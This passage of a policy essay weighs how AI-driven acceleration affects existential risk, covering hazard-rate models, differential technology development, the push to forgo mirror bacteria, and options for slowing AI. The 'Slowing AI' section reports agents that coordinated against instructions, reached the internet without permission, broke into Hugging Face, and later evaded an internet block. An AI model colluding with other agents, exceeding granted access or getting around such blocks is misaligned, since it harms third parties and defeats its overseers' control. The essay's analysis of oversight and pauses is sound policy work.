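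In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have defended the claim "surprisingly little, for its importance", and they offer the Kuznets curve as a defence. Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they believe the later model answers his criticism. That model includes a mechanism that could end the time of perils, but this isn't evidence that the real hazard rate will fall. In his first draft on the subject, Aschenbrenner wrote that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if a larger economy added a great deal of risk and returns to research diminished quickly.

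The earlier comparison between 18% and 2% also depends on what comes afterwards. A society that makes a century of progress in ten years spends the other ninety at the new level. If the hazard rate there is 0.05% a year, its total risk over the century is about 6%. At 0.2% the total is 18%, exactly the same as at today's pace, and at 0.4% it is 32%. The slower society will eventually face the same later hazard, so over all of time it still has more total risk, provided that both become safe in the end. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive in this century could reasonably prefer to go slowly. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point in their slides, although people usually expect concern for the distant future to be the reason for caution.)

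If no safe period ever comes, an eventual catastrophe is already certain, so acceleration cannot make it more likely, but it can make it happen sooner. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year now and will rise permanently to 1% a year once people reach a certain level of technology. Civilisation would last another 186 years on average if they took a century to reach that level, but only 109 years if they took ten.

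A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if the hazard rate is low today and a very high peak lies ahead, it might be better not to advance toward it. At a risk of 0.1% a year, people could wait about 350 years before the accumulated risk matched that of a peak with a 30% chance of catastrophe. Waiting forever would still end in catastrophe, but a century's delay would be worthwhile if people used it to cut the danger of the peak from 30% to less than about 23%.

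### Whether policy would keep up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner is far more competent than any real government. In the long run of their simulation, technology would let people consume 2% more each year, but the planner raises consumption by only 0.8%. After a century at those rates, people would be giving up about 70% of what they could consume for the sake of safety. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or about 0.0001% of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true effort, because regulation also makes people forgo consumption and many safety measures serve several purposes. Even so, the effort would have to grow enormously to match the planner's.

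Low safety spending today is consistent with their model, in which the planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard rate peaks, and the rate starts to fall only once spending begins. However, they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that even governments that care little about the distant future should already be spending much more.

Rivalry between states could keep the hazard rate high even in a rich world. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the post that introduced Aschenbrenner's first draft, argues that fear of conquest can drive states to develop dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". This is Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability. The United States grew much richer during the Cold War but kept building nuclear weapons because its leaders were worried about the Soviet Union.

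Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of how policy could fail. Suppose safeguards improve over time regardless of what researchers do, so that the hazard rate equals the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, cumulative risk stays finite and humanity may survive. If acceleration makes technology grow faster than in direct proportion to time, cumulative risk grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain.

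Their main result also requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together, which AI is unlikely to achieve. Even if AI designs pathogens and vaccines equally quickly, building a factory to make the vaccines may still take time, so the world would reach a combination of technologies that it would never have had at the old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that encouraging vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens, an example of differential technology development, may reduce the danger of pandemics more than any change in the overall speed of research. They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model.

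How much slowing down helps depends on what people do with the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts at nearly everything. Gan puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control at 75% if companies go at full speed, a judgement borrowed from the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. One proposed rule stretches the period to 30 months by reserving most computing power for customers and safety research. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. Under ten assumptions about how safety research works, rules of this kind lower that chance by 15 to 71 points.

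That gain comes partly from doing more safety research and only partly from having more time. Gan stresses that his figures rest on judgements and that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Yet whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk depends on that quantity, so it is as important an unknown as b.

### Speed and preparation time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with the argument about shrinking preparation time that faster progress can make each year more dangerous for a while. Both also imply that total risk can rise if technology speeds up but safeguards don't, since the example of safeguards that improve only with the passage of time is an extreme version of premise 3. Neither proves that a tenfold acceleration would be worse overall, and MacAskill and Moorhouse decline to claim that it would be.

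The disagreement is over whether the hazard at a new level of technology depends on how quickly a society reached it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, a society that got there in ten years is as safe as one that took a hundred. The argument that faster progress shortens preparation time implies that the faster society is less safe, because its treaties are not yet ratified and its factories are unfinished. This extra danger comes from speed, so it counts as transition risk, and anyone who thinks preparation is slow should expect a large b.

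*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models risk as depending on how far AI capabilities have moved beyond what people can make safe. In this model, companies face no risk if they advance exactly as fast as safety allows, but companies that have already gone too far stay in danger even if they pause. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers an extension in which a harmful technology can become safe as institutions and countermeasures develop, but does so more slowly once it is widely used.

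The two effects can also oppose each other. In the earlier example of an easy defence, the defence arrived well before the threat at today's pace, but tenfold acceleration left people unprotected for three years. The same acceleration reduces cumulative state risk from 0.2 to 0.02. It therefore lowers total risk unless the extra hazard in those three years exceeds 6% a year.

Whether faster progress raises total risk depends on the threat. Suppose 10,000 people could make a pathogen, each with a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year, and any release would be an existential catastrophe. The three unprotected years then add 0.03 to cumulative risk, and the faster society has a total risk of about 5%, compared with 18% at today's pace. If 100,000 people could make it, the three years add 0.3 and the total rises to about 27%. A pathogen that would kill hundreds of millions of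 people but leave civilisation able to recover adds nothing to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's total in either case, though most governments would consider those three years the worst part of the acceleration.

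## Changing the order and the pace of new technologies

That example leaves three years without a defence because it assumes that the threat is 30 years of research away, that the defence needs ten years of research and five years of other work that AI does not speed up, and that AI makes research ten times faster. People could close the gap by finishing the defence sooner, choosing never to develop the threat, or slowing AI so that research accelerates less.

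### Bringing protection forward

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive, an idea now usually called differential technology development. He thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how soon it came relative to others. With nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. With biology, he wanted to speed up vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

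Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into advice for funders and regulators in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). Besides defences, such as respirators, they recommend speeding up safety features that make a risky technology less dangerous, and substitutes that provide the same benefits with less risk. They conclude that changing the order can help even when the harmful technology is already in wide use. For example, governments subsidised solar power, a substitute for coal, long after coal had spread around the world.

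Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, emphasised speed more. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called his position "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, to distinguish it from the view that all technology should advance as fast as possible. He favours technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and that work without putting anyone in charge of everyone else. Clean indoor air meets both conditions, unlike Bostrom's freedom tags, which would put some people in charge of the rest.

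*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) studies a similar problem, how to guide innovation so that it creates better-paid jobs. It finds that steering is worth more when social safety nets are less efficient, because governments then can't cheaply compensate the people who lose out. By the same logic, steering should be worth a great deal when the harm is a catastrophe, because people who die can't be compensated. But the paper's model is about wages and provides no estimate of how far a subsidy can bring forward a protective invention.

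The usual tools are money and access to computing power. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues list tax incentives, prizes, allocations of computing power and advance market commitments. In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that does not exist yet, so a company can invest in developing it without worrying whether anyone will buy it.

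A government with a fixed budget would often do better to pay for factories, stockpiles and installation than for more discoveries, which AI may soon make cheap anyway. In the example above, speeding up research on the defence to a hundred times today's pace instead of ten would cut the gap only from 3 years to 2.1. Reducing the slow work from five years to two would close the gap completely, as would holding research on the threat to five times today's pace.

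### Predicting what is protective

Differential technology development works only if people can tell which research is protective, and they have sometimes been wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research in the 2010s. It later helped turn language models into commercial products such as ChatGPT, which drew far more money into the race to build more capable systems. The method also made models more likely to follow instructions, and people still disagree about whether that benefit outweighed its contribution to the race.

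The same tool can often help both defenders and attackers. AI that finds flaws in software, for example, helps maintainers repair them and attackers exploit them. In their earlier paper on measuring AI research, Chan and colleagues suggest that what matters in such cases is whether defenders can use the tool before harmful uses spread. A developer could give it to the people who maintain important software a few months before releasing it to everyone. Defenders would then have it first, and no one would need to classify the technology as good or bad.

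A funder can help defences arrive before threats even if it sometimes misjudges which of the two a project will advance. Suppose each project brings either a defence or a threat forward by one year, and the funder guesses correctly 70% of the time. Each project then moves defences forward by an average of 0.4 years relative to threats. At 50%, the average gain is zero, and the funding only makes both arrive sooner. Guesses are probably much better than that for equipment that has no use in an attack and works against any threat, such as respirators and air filters. They are probably less reliable for basic research in virology. The mousepox researchers, for example, did not know what they had made until the mice died.

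### Forgoing a technology: mirror life

Some threats may have no adequate defence, in which case developing protection sooner wouldn't help much. Mirror life is the clearest current example. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution can't produce one, because it would have to reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, but chemists might eventually assemble one from synthetic parts.

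In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut. The immune system normally clears them, but a mirror bacterium could keep multiplying. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many other predators might be unable to digest it. It could also find food, since common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form.

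Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had started out sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria. They extrapolated much of their argument from experiments on single molecules. As The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out, nobody could confirm some of these predictions without making the organism.

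The usual precautions look weak against mirror bacteria. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but once it existed, somebody else could remove that dependence fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, and breeders might produce resistant crops, but nobody could protect every forest and ocean. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) calls prevention "the only reliable defense". In the slack model, the defence never arrives, so the only way to avoid a gap is to prevent anyone from creating the bacterium.

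Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria be banned and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some ingredients. They proposed no new limits on ordinary work with mirror molecules, which resist breakdown in the body and are useful in drugs.

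The response was quick compared with the treaties described earlier. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. A few months after the warning, two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror life had stopped. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board recommended a global forum to develop rules, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. The Straits Times reports that in July the US government ruled out federal funding for making mirror organisms by classifying this work as dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism harmful new abilities).

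There is no global ban, the newspaper reports, and many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, also finds that prevention is proving harder than the level of agreement would suggest, partly because scientists can't agree at what point research should stop. The methods that would lead to a mirror bacterium also lead to useful drugs and ordinary synthetic cells, so stopping early sacrifices real benefits, while stopping late leaves little margin for error.

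### Whether AI changes the estimate

The 38 scientists judged that the ability to create mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" and would take large investments. The article in Think Global Health gave a range of ten to thirty years, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) gives the same range. Counting from each publication date, the earliest date has moved back by about two years. Slow progress could explain the change, but it seems more likely that nobody has recalculated a round number.

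There are reasons to expect a shorter wait. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported assembling a simple synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Building a mirror bacterium would require similar skills, although SpudCell was not a mirror cell and The Straits Times does not count it as alive. The newspaper also cites a January essay in which Dario Amodei argued that AI more capable than any then available could considerably shorten the time needed to build a mirror bacterium.

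Suppose 30% of the remaining work on mirror life consists of laboratory steps that AI can't shorten, and AI makes the rest ten times as fast. Work that would have taken ten years would then take 3.7, and work that would have taken thirty would take about eleven. If AI can't shorten half the work, the range becomes 5.5 to 16.5 years. Nobody has measured this share for mirror life, so these figures are only a rough indication. They suggest, however, that the ten-year minimum is a poor guide to how long governments have if AI research accelerates soon.

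AI could also change who is able to create mirror life. For now, voluntary restraint works because only a few well-funded laboratories could make serious progress, and their scientists have heard the warning. If AI lowered the cost and skill required, more groups could do the work, and restraint by those few laboratories would matter less. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports RAND's view that there are few reliable early warning signs, and that some people might go ahead because they rejected the science or believed they could control the organism as a weapon. The scientists' agreement to hold back therefore needs to become law while the work is still difficult.

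### Why agreement was easier than usual

In 2002, Bostrom doubted that technologies with large commercial potential could be stopped, but mirror bacteria have very little such potential. They might make mirror molecules more cheaply, but chemists can already make them in other ways. James Smith, one of the 38, told 80,000 Hours that people are used to technologies such as AI and nuclear power, where massive risks come with potentially massive benefits. No company depended on mirror bacteria for its business, and no government had stockpiled them as weapons.

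The military case is weak too, since an organism that infected every country would infect the one that released it, so even rivals have a reason to agree. RAND recommends that the United States work with China from the start, because an agreement among allies alone might convince China that the allies were hiding a programme.

AI is almost the opposite of mirror life. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme combined. Each new model can earn money within weeks, and governments expect military advantages from AI. The fact that scientists quickly gave up mirror life is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would give up, or even postpone, more capable AI. It may be a better guide to other technologies that are dangerous, unprofitable and not yet invented.

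### Slowing AI

Slowing AI would delay every threat that AI brings forward, including those nobody has thought of. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much a company's AI may improve within a given period, or require adequate safety measures before allowing further improvement. Governments could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular AI research projects in an emergency.

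Companies paused some work in 2026, briefly and mostly because something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test instead coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* that it had paused one type of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got around a block on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By December, outside testers were publishing results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay to OpenAI's products was a few months at most.

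Amodei asked for more than that in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, where he called for "an extra year or two". He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace progress and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

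President Trump had dismissed the idea of guardrails within days of the essay, and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China agreed that month to begin a dialogue on AI. None of these steps set a limit on the pace of progress.

### What an extra year or two would buy

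In the slack model, the value of a delay depends on how people use it. Suppose the tenfold acceleration in the opening example begins in two years instead of today. The threat then arrives in year 4.8 instead of year 3, but the defence is ready in year 7.8 instead of year 6. People are still unprotected for three years, because the slow work can't begin until the research on the defence is finished, and the delay has postponed that research too.

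If the defence already has a design and construction starts today, the delay is much more useful. The defence is ready in year 5 either way, but the delay shortens the time between the threat's arrival and the defence's from two years to about ten weeks. Two extra years of warning would therefore help a country that was already filling its stockpiles far more than one that was waiting to see what the threat would be.

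Slower acceleration would help in both cases. If research ran at four times today's pace instead of ten, the gap in the opening example would disappear. The speed of research while people are preparing matters more for that defence than the date the acceleration starts.

### Starting earlier to lower the peak

This is also why MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the opposite of a pause. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they suggest that starting the intelligence explosion earlier could spread it over a longer period and lower its top speed. Their other two ways to slow the fastest phase are regulation, such as compulsory safety tests before a model's release, and a lead large enough to let the leading country go slowly.

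The proposal relies on AI software having limited room left to improve. Improvements that researchers make now, at a human pace, leave fewer for AI to make when it takes over the research, so the feedback loop runs out sooner. An early start would also come when there were fewer chips to run AI researchers on. And people would have longer to use good AI advice before the most dangerous technologies arrived.

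By Chan and colleagues' figures, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If twenty doublings remained when AI took over the research, progress would end up about 240 times as fast as at the start, compared with about 16 times if only ten remained. The time needed to train each new system would probably keep the real peak well below 240, but using up half the doublings beforehand would still lower it a lot.

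However, nobody knows how many doublings remain. If there are hundreds, using up ten of them early barely lowers the peak, and people give up years of preparation for almost no benefit. Starting earlier also brings forward the first dangerous capabilities, perhaps before anyone has built defences against them. The argument for starting early is also convenient for companies that want to go as fast as possible anyway. Speeding up AI on purpose would be a gamble without better evidence about how much room for improvement remains.

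By the same reasoning, however, some pauses would delay the acceleration but also make it faster. If companies stopped training for two years but kept installing chips, and the computing power for running models doubled each year, they would resume training with four times as much. A pause that also limited new chips would avoid this, but it would cost the companies and their investors much more.

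### Enforcement, competition and delayed cures

A limit on AI progress is hard to check because companies use their best systems internally before anyone outside sees them. Chan and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside the companies, much as American regulators station inspectors at nuclear power plants. The auditors could see how much computing power went to AI research and whether a company had exceeded an agreed limit. They would have more trouble spotting an algorithm that achieved the same result with less computing power. If the limit were between rival states, the auditors would also need access to some of each side's most valuable secrets.

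A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to its competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and no longer expected to pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. A company that stopped for two years would therefore lose its lead long before it resumed, unless the others stopped too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that those behind could agree to let the leader keep its lead if it promised to share power and benefits with them, but they admit that making such a promise believable would be very hard.

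A delay would also harm patients. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by a year would lead to about six million more deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold, about 1.2 billion deaths, by half a percentage point. That seems achievable if people use the year to prepare, but unlikely otherwise. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and the share prevented in the first year would probably be much lower because new treatments would still have to go through trials.

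Governments could also misuse the power to slow AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. In a January 2025 essay, Buterin described a system meant to prevent this, in case milder rules proved too weak. Large AI computers would need a new authorisation each week from several international bodies, and one authorisation would cover every machine in the world. The bodies could cut computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, but could not exempt any one country or company. Manufacturers would have to build this requirement into the chips years in advance.

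### Choosing between them

| Approach | Cost | Who has to cooperate | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing protection forward | Billions of dollars for the main pandemic defences | Nobody at first; one government or funder can start | Up to several years per threat, if a defence exists |
| Forgoing a technology | Its benefits, which are small for mirror life | Everyone able to create it | Possibly decades, but for one technology |
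| Slowing AI | Later cures and lost revenue | The leading AI companies, and eventually the United States and China | Weeks or months so far; Amodei asked for one or two years |

Protective work is the best place to start, because it requires no agreement and most of it would be useful even if AI progress stalled. It also determines how useful delays and bans are, since a delay helps most when the slow part of a defence is already under way. A ban makes sense for the few technologies that are extremely dangerous, offer little benefit and have no good defence against them, and it is easiest before anyone has invested in them.

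Of these options, slowing AI would affect the widest range of technologies, but it is the least certain to happen. Companies and governments had committed to so little by the end of 2026 that it would be reckless to plan on getting the extra year or two. But a slowdown would need inspectors, methods of checking compliance and chips with built-in limits, which all take years to prepare. If nobody develops them now, governments will not be able to slow AI even if they become convinced they need to.
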